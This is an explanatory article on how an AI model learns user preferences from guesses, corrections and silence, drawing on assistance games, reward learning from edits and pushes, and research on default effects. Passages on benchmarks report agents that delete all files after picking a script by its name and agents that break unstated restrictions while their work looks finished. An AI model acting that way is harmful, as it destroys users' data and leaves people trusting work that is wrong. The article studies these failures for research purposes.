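# Defaults, anchoring and under-correction when an assistant guesses what a person wants

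## How an assistant learns by guessing and being corrected

People who ask for help seldom say everything the helper needs to know. A request for a flight to Lisbon and somewhere to stay leaves open the seat, the departure time, the part of town and the price. A software assistant can ask about these details, or it can fill them in with its best estimate, finish the work and rely on the person to change whatever is wrong. A committed guess is an action or draft that an assistant produces from its best estimate of what the person wants, without asking first. Guess-and-correct is the strategy of making a committed guess and then learning from whether and how the person changes it.

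How much the assistant learns depends on how it interprets the person's response. People leave in place things they would not have chosen, and when they do make a change, they may stop short of what they wanted. It is therefore too simple to assume that a change means the guess was wrong and silence means it was right.

### The assistance game

The standard model of this situation is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which specifies what the human wants. At the start, θ and an initial state are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the state of the world and choose an action, both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and each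 observes what the other did. The robot's only goal is to maximise the human's reward, so it benefits from inferring θ from the human's behaviour while it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so an error in that belief carries over into everything the robot does next.

The paper's example is a small workshop. The person can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person very slightly prefers paperclips. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the robot initially treats every θ as equally likely and assumes the person is acting as if alone, it can infer from the two paperclips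 only that θ is above one half. Its estimate of θ rises to 0.75 on average, and it makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to the person, but 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person would have done better to make one of each at the start, giving up 0.04 in value, provided the robot understood this as a sign of near-indifference. The same behaviour therefore supports different conclusions about θ, depending on how the robot assumes the person chose it.

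For years researchers solved such games only for toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the current large-scale example, uses a version of the building game Minecraft in which θ is the house the person wants, one of more than 10^400 possibilities. Each block that either player places or removes correctly earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. The system trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action, and uses the predictions to search ahead through possible moves. Working with a simulated builder, it built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from about 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

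Training of this kind also needs a model of the person, and the choice of model made a large difference. Simulated builders that only maximised reward predicted real builders' actions poorly, so the team settled on a model that combined imitation of recorded play with planning. The recorded players saw a transparent blueprint of the goal laid over the scene, which must have made misplaced blocks easy to spot. Few people who ask an assistant for something have a blueprint to compare with the result.

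Theory has since moved to repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which θ can change from round to round, and each human action both earns reward and signals θ. The paper gives efficient learning methods whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. However, the assistant in this model observes the reward after every round, while a travel assistant sees only whether the traveller changed the seat, not how much they liked it.

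### Asking, hedging and guessing

An assistant that does not know θ has three broad strategies. It can ask first and act on the answer. It can start with actions that are good under every θ, as the Minecraft assistant does when it digs out a foundation, which takes very little knowledge of the house. Or it can guess and be corrected. The Minecraft assistant sometimes builds the walls too tall, and when the player breaks one of the extra blocks, it infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks.

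In the workshop, 50 of each item is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth anything from 0 to 90. Making 50 of each protects the person from a bad result, but the robot gives up the chance of a much better one and learns nothing about θ from making the batch.

Guessing is appealing partly because it saves questions. Answering questions takes time and attention, and fixing a wrong guess with one click may take less of both. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, model assistance as a conversation in which a person can follow an action with a correction, and they find that a question is often unnecessary when corrections take little effort.

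A question is also of little use to someone who does not yet know the answer. The original game avoids this difficulty because the human sees θ from the start. *Beyond expert users* (2026), a paper on how assistants might help people form preferences, drops that assumption. In one run it describes, a shopper wants a plain A-line dress without a hood or pockets. GPT-5.2 asks 20 clarifying questions, repeating several, and the shopper can answer only some of them. The shopper discovers which other features matter when the model describes actual dresses in detail, and the model finds the right dress on the last turn. A concrete draft can likewise help someone discover what they want when they could not have described it in advance.

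*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a person who learns the value of several options by trying them, and an assistant that learns from the person's choices. Assistance improved the results of most of the learning strategies the paper simulated. But an assistant that ignored that the person was still learning could leave them worse off than if they had no assistant.

### How often current agents guess

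Agents built on today's language models often guess. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 130 incomplete requests in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agents could infer some of the missing details from a record of 3,051 past events, but only the user could supply the rest. Another language model played the user and would answer any question, yet the best agent on this measure asked for only about 44% of the details that only the user could supply. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but got everything right, including personal details, in only 47.7% of tasks.

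Other benchmarks from the same month found the same pattern, though the rates depend heavily on the set-up. On tasks that call for information, *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found that only two models asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases: GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%). Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 53% were about something the user had already stated and only 24% were about something the user had left out. On tasks that call for an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the work first, and most of these questions were requests for confirmation. They asked in 16% of cases when the user told them to go ahead.

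How often an assistant asks clarifying questions also depends on the software around the model. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. On incomplete or ambiguous tasks, the average rate of clarifying questions was between 8.5% and 10.7% in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. When the user had restrictions in mind but did not state them, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, as many as with full instructions, but broke a restriction in every completed run. Such work looks finished, so a person who glances at it may see no reason to object.

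*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise an ambiguous query when asked to judge it, but rarely ask a clarifying question when they have to answer it. Failing to notice the ambiguity therefore does not fully explain why they don't ask.

Guessing first and being corrected later also makes sense only when the person can still undo the guess, and some guesses can't be undone. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine older models 30 ambiguous computer tasks designed to provoke rash assumptions. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts. Agents often chose a script by its name alone and deleted all the files. Across the 30 tasks, the models started on this kind of action 74.0% of the time on average and completed it 42.6% of the time.

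### A window seat and a price ceiling

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to arrange a short trip. Without asking about either choice, the assistant books a window seat, because the traveller's past flights show more window seats than aisle seats, and limits its hotel search to rooms under $150 a night. The seat is a guess from past flights, which can be wrong if the traveller's preference has changed. Ning and colleagues, for example, include tasks in which a user's older flights are mostly window seats and the recent ones are all aisle seats. The price limit is a guess about this particular trip, and past bookings may have little bearing on it.

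A user can correct only the guesses they notice. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often leave them unstated. It gives the example of someone who relies on public transport and books a room around a travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car. Stating an assumption lets the user object to it, as in an exchange from *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026). An assistant enters a trip to a framing shop in a user's calendar and mentions that it filled in two details itself, and the user replies that it should have asked for the arrival time.

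Now suppose that the traveller changes nothing. This is an acceptance, which means only that the person leaves the guess unchanged, for whatever reason. There are at least five possible reasons:

- The booking is right. The traveller wanted a window seat and would have set about the same ceiling.
- The booking is wrong but not worth fixing. On a two-hour flight, a mild preference for the aisle may not justify a visit to the airline's website.
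- The traveller did not notice the error. The seat is one line in a confirmation email. The ceiling is harder still to notice, because it works by keeping dearer hotels off the list.
- The traveller took the booking as advice. The assistant has access to far more prices and seat maps, so perhaps it had grounds for choosing the window, and perhaps $150 is what a decent room costs in that city.
- The traveller now prefers it. They have come to look forward to the view, or to think of $150 as the proper price, and would make the same choice if someone asked them afresh. The day before, they would have chosen differently.

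A simple learner treats every acceptance as confirmation that the booking was right, but a traveller may accept a wrong booking for several reasons. If the error wasn't worth fixing, the acceptance shows at most that the traveller's preference for something else is weak. If the traveller never noticed the seat, the acceptance gives no information about which seat they prefer. If they took the booking as advice, their acceptance just repeats the assistant's own estimate, which the assistant then counts twice. If they have come to like the booking, the agreement is real, but the assistant's guess helped to produce it.

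The simple learner's assumption also appears in current work. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering test, the simulated user corrects an answer that fails to address the user's intent and accepts any other answer. The researchers recognise that people may behave differently. They ran a further test with an inattentive simulated user, and they call evaluation with real people an important next step.

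A correction is any response in which the person changes the guess or says what should replace it. Suppose the assistant guesses a ceiling of $150 a night, but the traveller would pay up to $200. Leaving the ceiling at $150 is a missed correction, which means a wrong guess is left unchanged. Raising it to $180 is a partial correction, a change in the right direction that does not go far enough. Under-correction covers both. If $150 had been right, changing it to $180 would be an over-correction, a change to a correct guess. A partial correction is possible for a price, but not for a choice between window and aisle.

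Two quantities describe under-correction. The correction rate, c, is the probability that a person corrects a wrong guess. If travellers change six of every ten wrong seat guesses, c is 0.6. The anchor weight, w, is the share of the distance between the guess and the true preference that remains after a correction. The traveller who prefers $200 but corrects a guess of $150 to only $180 leaves $20 of the $50 gap, so w is 0.4.

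Three psychological tendencies contribute to such shortfalls. The default effect is people's tendency to choose an option more often because it takes effect unless they change it. Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a value they saw first. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. Any of these can make a traveller with a wrong booking behave much like one with a right booking. How strongly an acceptance supports the guess therefore depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the acceptance is if the guess is right than if it is wrong.

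## How a reward learner reads a correction or its absence

To calculate a likelihood ratio, an assistant needs a model of how people decide what to correct. Most reward learners, the programs that estimate θ from a person's behaviour, use a version of a model that psychologists and economists also apply to human choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that it can describe demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off.

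### Behaviour as a choice between options

The model treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options. The person is more likely to pick an option the better it is under θ, but does not always pick the best. If R(x; θ) is the reward of option x, the probability of choosing x is

P(x | θ) = exp(β R(x; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(x′; θ)),

where the sum runs over every option x′ in the set. The number β describes how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and their behaviour carries no information about θ. When β is very large they almost always take the best option, so the learner can conclude that the chosen option is worth at least as much as every other. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula for someone who settles for less than the best. If all the learner knows is how far the person's choices fall short on average, this is the distribution that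 adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

The learner then reverses the formula with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | x) ∝ P(x | θ) P(θ).

The learner starts with a probability for each candidate θ, multiplies each by the probability that a person with that θ would have chosen x, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The options the person did not choose affect the result, because they appear in the sum. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses a grid with a rug in it, and a person bends its path away from the rug. Every correction the person could have made leads to the same goal, so the correction shows that they want the robot off the rug, but not how much they care about reaching the goal.

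Rewards depend on what a robot or assistant does, so the learner also has to translate each option into behaviour. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug and a person pushes the arm down. The option set contains every displacement the person could have given the arm at that moment. The learner turns each one into a complete path by bending the planned path smoothly through the new point while keeping its start and end fixed.

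When a person edits a draft, their options are all the texts they could have left in its place, including the draft itself. No learner can list them all, and many consider only the draft and the edited version. These learners can conclude only that the edited version is better than the draft, whereas a choice from all possible texts would mean it was probably close to what the person wanted.

The learner also treats doing nothing as a choice. If someone watching a robot could press its off switch but doesn't, the learner treats this as choosing the rest of the robot's planned path over switching it off. Similarly, if the traveller leaves the seat alone, the learner treats this as choosing the window over the aisle.

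Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may get such an option set wrong because it never observes the set directly. A traveller who never noticed the seat had no real option to change it, so the likelihood ratio for their inaction is 1. A learner that assumes they compared the window with the aisle will still count that inaction as evidence that they prefer the window.

### What an acceptance rules out

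Even someone who notices every error will leave some of them in place. Suppose β is 2 and a correction costs the person 1 unit of reward in time and attention. They can leave the guess or replace it with exactly what they want. If the best outcome is worth 0, leaving a guess that is d units worse is worth −d, and correcting it is worth −1. The probability that they leave it is then

P(leave | d) = exp(−2d) / (exp(−2d) + exp(−2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(2(d − 1))).

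The table gives the result for three guesses. Its last column shows the probabilities the learner should assign after an acceptance if it began by assigning one third to each of the three cases.

| How much worse than the best | Probability of leaving it alone | Likelihood ratio in favour of a right guess | Probability after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a right guess) | 0.881 | 1 | 68% |
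| 1.2 units | 0.401 | 2.2 | 31% |
| 3 units | 0.018 | 49 | 1% |

When the person accepts the guess, the probability of a large error falls from 33% to 1%, but the probability of a small error falls only from 33% to 31%. A learner that took acceptance as proof that the guess was right would be wrong almost a third of the time in this example, even though the person notices everything and has no bias towards the guess.

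In this example, the correction rate c is 0.60 for the small error and 0.98 for the large one, so a person's average rate depends on which errors the assistant makes and is not a fixed trait. The model also predicts some over-correction. A person with β = 2 changes a right guess 12% of the time, although they gain nothing by it.

The evidence weakens further when a correction takes more effort. At an effort of 3 units, the person leaves the right guess alone with probability 0.998, the small error with probability 0.97 and the large error with probability 0.50. An acceptance is only about twice as probable for the right guess as for the large error, which is 3 units worse. If the traveller has to ring the airline to change a seat, the assistant should learn much less from their silence than if they could change it with one tap. To adjust for this, it needs to estimate both the effort and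 β.

### Models in which silence means "good enough"

Other learners replace this gradual curve with a sharp boundary. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) assume that an expert supervising a robot regards some combinations of situation and action as good enough. The expert does nothing while the robot stays among them, even if they would have acted differently, but takes over and steers it back as soon as it leaves. In the example above, a person with a very large β would behave this way, leaving guesses less than 1 unit worse than the best and correcting those more than 1 unit worse.

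The learning method gives each pair of situation and action a penalty score. It pushes the score below a fixed threshold where the expert did nothing, and above the threshold for the short stretch just before the expert took over. During the takeover, it gives the expert's action a lower penalty than the alternatives. The robot therefore learns the boundary of acceptable behaviour, but not which acceptable behaviour the expert likes best. Similarly, a traveller who accepts ceilings of $150 and $170 has shown that both are tolerable, but might prefer either one or a different figure.

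The expert's inaction was useful evidence when the group taught a small robot car to take a sharp corner. *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), a longer account of the work, compares the group's method, which also learns from inaction, with one that learns only from the stretches when the expert was driving. The second method needed fewer samples of expert driving to avoid collisions, 223 against 311, but it had learned mostly from emergency recoveries, and the car weaved. Its steering scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for the group's method and 0.0114 for a human driver.

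The human supervisor in that test had practised intervening at a consistent level of danger. In simulation, an expert who almost never intervened taught the car too little, because it received neither corrections nor demonstrations. An expert with inconsistent standards limited how well the car could drive, because the learner classified some bad actions as good and some good ones as bad.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, return to a gradual threshold and add the person's expectations. In their model a person intervenes with probability

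Φ(value of their own action − value they expect from the robot's action − k),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k stands for the effort of intervening. If k is 1 and the gap in value is 0, 1.2 or 3, the person leaves the robot alone with probability 0.84, 0.42 or 0.02, which is very close to the β = 2 example. The stakes matter too: people are more likely to step in when a robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one.

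In this model, the person's decision to intervene depends on the action they expect, because they have to decide before they see what the robot does. If someone wrongly expects the robot to slow down near the jar, their inaction is evidence about their expectation, not about the quality of the robot's movement. The method therefore trains one network to estimate what the person expects and another to choose the robot's actions. Korkmaz and Bıyık nevertheless describe a decision not to intervene as a sign that the robot's actions were already good enough, although a high k in their formula produces the same inaction. In four simulated tasks, their method matched or beat the methods it was compared with, but the simulated people intervened according to the formula that the method assumes.

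A learner can infer more from the moments before an intervention than whether the robot was inside or outside a boundary. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people. They tried two accounts of how the robot's behaviour seems to a person before they correct it. In one, it gets steadily worse until they step in, and in the other, it improves to a peak and then gets worse. Comparisons between moments before the intervention helped most in predicting when people would correct the robot, while comparisons between the corrected path and the planned one helped most in inferring the person's goal. Using both kinds of comparison worked well for both purposes, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. This suggests that an assistant that shows its work in stages should record how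 far it had got when the user objected, as well as what the user changed.

### Why one correction changes many features

A correction contains more detail than silence, but the detail can mislead. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, describe a path by a list of features, such as the height of a mug above the table and the angle at which the robot holds it. θ is then a list of weights, one for each feature. When a person pushes the arm, the robot works out the path they seem to intend and applies the rule

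new θ = old θ + α (features of the intended path − features of the planned path),

where α sets the size of the step. Bajcsy and colleagues obtain this rule from the choice model by adding a penalty for the person's effort and then simplifying. The penalty does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the rule.

If nobody pushes the robot, the intended path is the same as the planned one, so its reward estimate θ does not change and it learns nothing. Spencer and colleagues' robot would instead take the lack of a push as approval. Ignoring silence discards evidence, but it also keeps the robot from mistaking an error the person didn't notice for something the person prefers.

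In a user study with a robot arm, people spent less time and effort correcting a robot that learned this way than one that returned to its old path after each push. The researchers chose the objective and showed participants the motion to aim for, so the study tested whether the robot could learn a known target from pushes, not how people push when they have only a rough idea of what they want.

The rule changes the weight of every feature the push alters, including those the person didn't mean to change. Suppose a person pushes the mug towards the table. Its height feature falls by 0.4, and because the arm is awkward to move, its tilt rises by 0.1. With α equal to 1, the weight on height falls by 0.4 as intended, but the weight on tilt also rises by 0.1. If the tilt weight was zero before the push, the robot's learned reward now favours tilting mugs.

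Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) deal with this in *Physical Interaction as Communication* by assuming that each push is meant to change one feature. The robot updates only the weight of the most likely feature, which in practice is the one that changed most. In the mug example, it would lower the weight on height and leave the weight on tilt unchanged. The drawback is that someone who wants to change two features has to push twice.

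That remedy works less well when several explanations fit a push about equally. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The same movement takes the arm further from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the push. Similarly, a traveller who moves from seat 23A to 8C may want the aisle, the front of the cabin or a quick exit.

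They replay the robot's motion unchanged while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the robot does the same thing each time, only the moved object can explain the edit. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When given corrections to the arm, none of the four models the paper compares could tell which object mattered. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, one model learned something close to the right rule. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the test shows that such edits can reveal which object matters, but not that ordinary users would make them.

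If each response is independent of the others once θ is known, the learner can multiply their probabilities, and Jeon and colleagues use this rule to combine different kinds of feedback. But corrections made in a series may not be independent, because people often make one with the next in mind. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two robot arms carry a bag of groceries and a person can move only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from an obstacle brings it closer to the other and squeezes the bag. A robot that considers this push alone learns that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues score the whole sequence, adding up the reward of each intermediate path and subtracting the effort of all the pushes. In their online and in-person studies, people conveyed what they wanted better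 to a robot that used this method than to one that treated each push separately or to one that looked only at the final path.

All these methods assume that a correction is at least an improvement. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. *Q-OIL* therefore uses corrections as soft guidance instead of copying them. A robot arm is hard to steer, and people may do better with a seat map or a price box, where they can specify exactly what they intend.

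### Learning from edits to text

A written draft is one of the easiest guesses to correct, and the edited version contains the full replacement. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study records from writing and coding assistants in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. Each record contains a request, the model's draft and the text the user ended up with. They call it an empty edit when the user leaves the draft unchanged. A developer can train a model on these records in three ways, which treat unedited passages differently.

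One way to learn from a user's edits is to train the model to produce the edited text. The training target then includes the passages the user left alone, treated the same as the passages they wrote. If the user changes nothing, the model trains on its own draft as though the user had written it, and so is trained to imitate any errors they missed.

Another way to learn from an edit is to train the model to prefer the edited text to the draft. This assumes only that the edit improved the draft, so it suits users who fix some problems and leave others. The training objective compares how much the model has raised the probability of each text. If the user changes nothing, the two texts are identical, so the comparison is always zero and the model learns nothing. In a partly edited draft, everything before the first change cancels out. Later unedited passages cancel only approximately, because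 the words before them differ.

The remaining method treats the size of the edit as a penalty and trains the model to reduce it. Misra and colleagues measure the edit by the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. If the user changes nothing, the penalty is 0. An email with the wrong meeting date therefore gets no penalty if the user doesn't spot the mistake and leaves the email unchanged, while a faultless email gets one if the user rewords the greeting. This training therefore favors text that people don't bother to change, whether or not it is what they want.

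In the paper's experiments, the results depended on how thorough the edits were. Another language model played the user, with hidden preferences about style. A thorough user applied all of them in every edit, and a partial user applied only some. The researchers then tested each trained model with the thorough user and measured how much editing its summaries needed, relative to their length. The untrained model scored about 0.95. Training on the thorough user's edited text cut this to 0.54, but training on the partial user's left it at 0.93, with wide variation between runs. The preference method did better with the partial user's edits, at 0.83, but scored 1.08 with the thorough user's, worse than the untrained model. Adding the two training objectives together cut the scores to 0.21 for the thorough user and 0.36 for the partial one. Misra and colleagues did not test the cost method, which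 they found hard to implement.

On the email-writing task, the preference method scored 0.34 regardless of which user supplied the edits, while training on the edited text scored 0.42 and 0.45. No single method is best for every user, so a developer needs some idea of how completely people correct drafts before choosing one.

Misra and colleagues' theory assumes that if text B is more probable than text A under the ideal model, a user is proportionally more likely to change A into B than B into A. This still holds if the user ignores half of all drafts at random, because the probabilities of both edits fall by half. It fails if the user checks clumsy drafts carefully but skims fluent ones. If A is fluent and wrong, the user will seldom change it into B, and the learner will underestimate how much better B is. For training on edited text, the theory also assumes that the user has some chance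 of turning any draft into the ideal response in a single edit. The smaller that chance, the more of the draft's faults the trained model may keep.

The edits in these experiments also came from a program that had been given the preferences it was enforcing. People's edits reflect their preferences less exactly. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which uses doctors' edits to clinical notes, warns against assuming that every edit can serve as a correct answer for training.

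### Four assumptions about the person

Although these learners differ in how they treat silence, they rely to varying degrees on four assumptions, which experiments with people can test:

- People notice errors. A person can choose between keeping a guess and changing it only if they know that there is something to change.
- The wish to correct depends only on the size of the error, once the effort of correcting is fixed. In the β = 2 example, a person leaves a guess that is 1.2 units worse with probability 0.40, whoever made the guess and however confident it looked.
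- The corrected value is the value the person wants. A learner that trains on corrected values would take the traveller's partial correction to $180 as the target. A learner that only compares the old and new values avoids this mistake, but it can't tell from the correction how much further to go.
- θ does not depend on the guess. Bayes' rule, as these learners use it, compares candidates for a θ that was fixed before the assistant acted. A traveller who has come to like the booked seat breaks this assumption.

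## Why people leave a preselected option in place

A learner that treats an uncorrected guess as a choice assumes that the person weighed it against the alternatives. Yet which option is preselected often matters a great deal, even when changing it takes one click, which suggests that people don't always do this. *Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices* (Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) describes a railway that began adding a seat reservation, costing up to two euros, to online bookings unless the customer unticked a box. The share of tickets with a reservation rose from 9% to 47%. Unless demand for reserved seats jumped at the same time, about four in five of the later reservations went to customers who would not have asked for one.

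Psychologists have proposed three reasons why people keep a default. Changing it takes effort. People may read it as a recommendation. It may also become the reference point from which they judge the other options, so that giving it up feels like a loss.

### Effort

Effort includes the physical work of making a change, such as finding a document or filling in a form, and the mental work of deciding what one wants. If effort alone keeps the guess in place, acceptance shows only that the person doesn't prefer another option strongly enough to make the effort of switching. A traveller who would pay $5 to avoid the trouble of changing seats may keep a preselected window seat but still prefer the aisle, as long as the aisle is worth less than $5 extra to them.

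Keeping a default suggests only that a person expects to gain less from switching than it would cost them. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, fitted a model of lifetime saving to workers' responses to pension defaults and estimated the cost of switching at about $250. That is lower than earlier estimates, but many people could still be mildly dissatisfied with a default and keep it. The gain they expect may also differ from the real one, since someone who has never worked out which pension fund suits them can't know what they are giving up by staying put.

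The harder it is to opt out of a default, the less we can infer about what people want from their keeping it. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards. It later required a notarised statement, which made remaining a donor weaker evidence of willingness.

### Endorsement

A preselected option can look like advice from whoever selected it, and accepting it then shows that the person trusts the advice. A traveller who would take any seat the assistant picked accepts right and wrong guesses equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their acceptance is no evidence that the guess was right. Someone who trusts the assistant only partly will still overrule it when they strongly prefer something else, so their acceptance at least rules out such a preference.

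Distrust also distorts the evidence of what people want. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) lists a study of computers, holiday packages and other products in which sceptical consumers moved away from the default. A traveller who suspects that an airline is paying the assistant to fill window seats might switch from a preselected window seat to the aisle, even though the window would have suited them. A system that took this over-correction at face value would record a preference for the aisle, when the traveller had switched because they distrusted the assistant.

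### The reference point

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, measured all three influences in one scenario. Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted 18 light bulbs in their renovated home. Some imagined incandescent bulbs costing $9 in total, and others imagined efficient fluorescent bulbs costing $54. The contractor offered to swap the bulbs without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 participants, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were installed. Assuming nobody rejected a type of bulb because it was already installed, fewer than half of the people who kept the incandescent bulbs would have switched to them from fluorescent ones.

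Participants also listed their thoughts about the decision, and they tended to list more reasons for the installed bulbs and to list them earlier. Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, which holds that people search their memory for reasons to choose one option and then the other, and that the first search leads them to find fewer reasons in the second. What participants said about how far they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes did not predict who kept the installed bulbs. In a second experiment, the time participants took to choose did not predict this either.

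A third experiment changed the order in which participants listed their reasons. When they first listed reasons in favour of the installed bulbs, the default shifted choices by 39 percentage points. When they first listed reasons in favour of the alternative, the shift was 7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment had 126 people spread over four conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest remaining effect. Still, the difference between the two shifts supports the idea that the order in which people consider the options helps cause the default effect.

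The scenario favoured the reference-point explanation because switching took almost no effort, the contractor asked directly whether the bulbs were all right, and no one had to live with the result. Dinner and colleagues expect effort and endorsement to matter more in other settings. Where the reference point does matter, a person who accepts the guess is expressing a preference that the guess has changed. Someone who keeps the incandescent bulbs may sincerely prefer them, but might have preferred the others if the contractor had fitted those.

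### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results from 55 studies, covering 73,675 people. Each study compared an opt-out condition, in which the option took effect unless people declined it, with an opt-in condition. The average effect was d = 0.68, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.83.

For a choice between two options, they converted shares to d with an arcsine transformation. In its usual form this is

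d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂,

where p₁ is the share choosing the option when it is the default and p₂ the share when it is not. An effect of 0.68 would raise a share of 33% to 67%, but a share of 5% only to 29%. Across the 38 data sets with choices of this kind, the average difference was 27 percentage points.

The interval describes the average, and some individual studies fell far outside it. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. White and colleagues describe one of the studies with a negative result, in which 75% of parents agreed to have their sons vaccinated against human papillomavirus when they had to opt in, and only 52% when they had to opt out.

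Defaults had larger effects on purchases of products and services and smaller effects on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would trigger each channel. Each extra point on the 0-to-2 endorsement scale was associated with an effect 0.32 larger. Designs that presented the default as the status quo had effects 0.31 larger than designs that did not, although this result weakened in a stricter analysis. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much, and none required anything as demanding as a trip to a notary. Most of the variation between studies remained unexplained after these adjustments.

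Defaults are a type of nudge, and a dispute about nudges in general raises the question of whether the published average is too high. Mertens et al. (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects, found an average of 0.43, and reported a moderate bias towards publishing positive results. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged the bias severe. After they corrected for it, the average was 0.04, and the data were about as probable with an average effect as without one.

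In this reanalysis, the evidence for defaults was stronger than for most nudges, but not decisive. *How well do nudges work*, a summary of the Mertens analysis, places defaults in the group of nudges that change the structure of a decision. For that group, Maier and colleagues found a corrected average of 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and they call the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23, and the data were about three times as probable if an effect existed than if none did. In another reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also found an average near zero, but named defaults as a possible exception.

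Some nudges could still work even if the average effect were near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that both corrections assume the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative results. The data would also fit a lopsided distribution in which most nudges do little and a few do a lot, and the published results alone cannot show which is right. Replication Index estimates that about seven in ten of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

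Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They advise caution because one of their two tests is unreliable when results vary this much. For an assistant, the variation matters more than the exact average, because assuming a fixed shift of 27 points would make it discount acceptances of the default too heavily in some settings and far too little in others.

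### A pension plan that enrolled people automatically

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000), the field study that did most to establish the default effect, shows how large it can be. It examined the 401(k) plan, a workplace pension account, at a large American health-care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees who wanted to join had to sign up and choose a contribution rate and investments. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically at 3% of pay and put all the money in a low-risk money market fund. Employees could opt out or change the rate or the fund at any time.

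Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, once each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period for joining, but a separate comparison suggested this made little difference.

Of all employees hired under automatic enrolment, 61% also kept the company's settings, saving exactly 3% in the default fund. Only 1% of employees hired earlier had chosen this combination.

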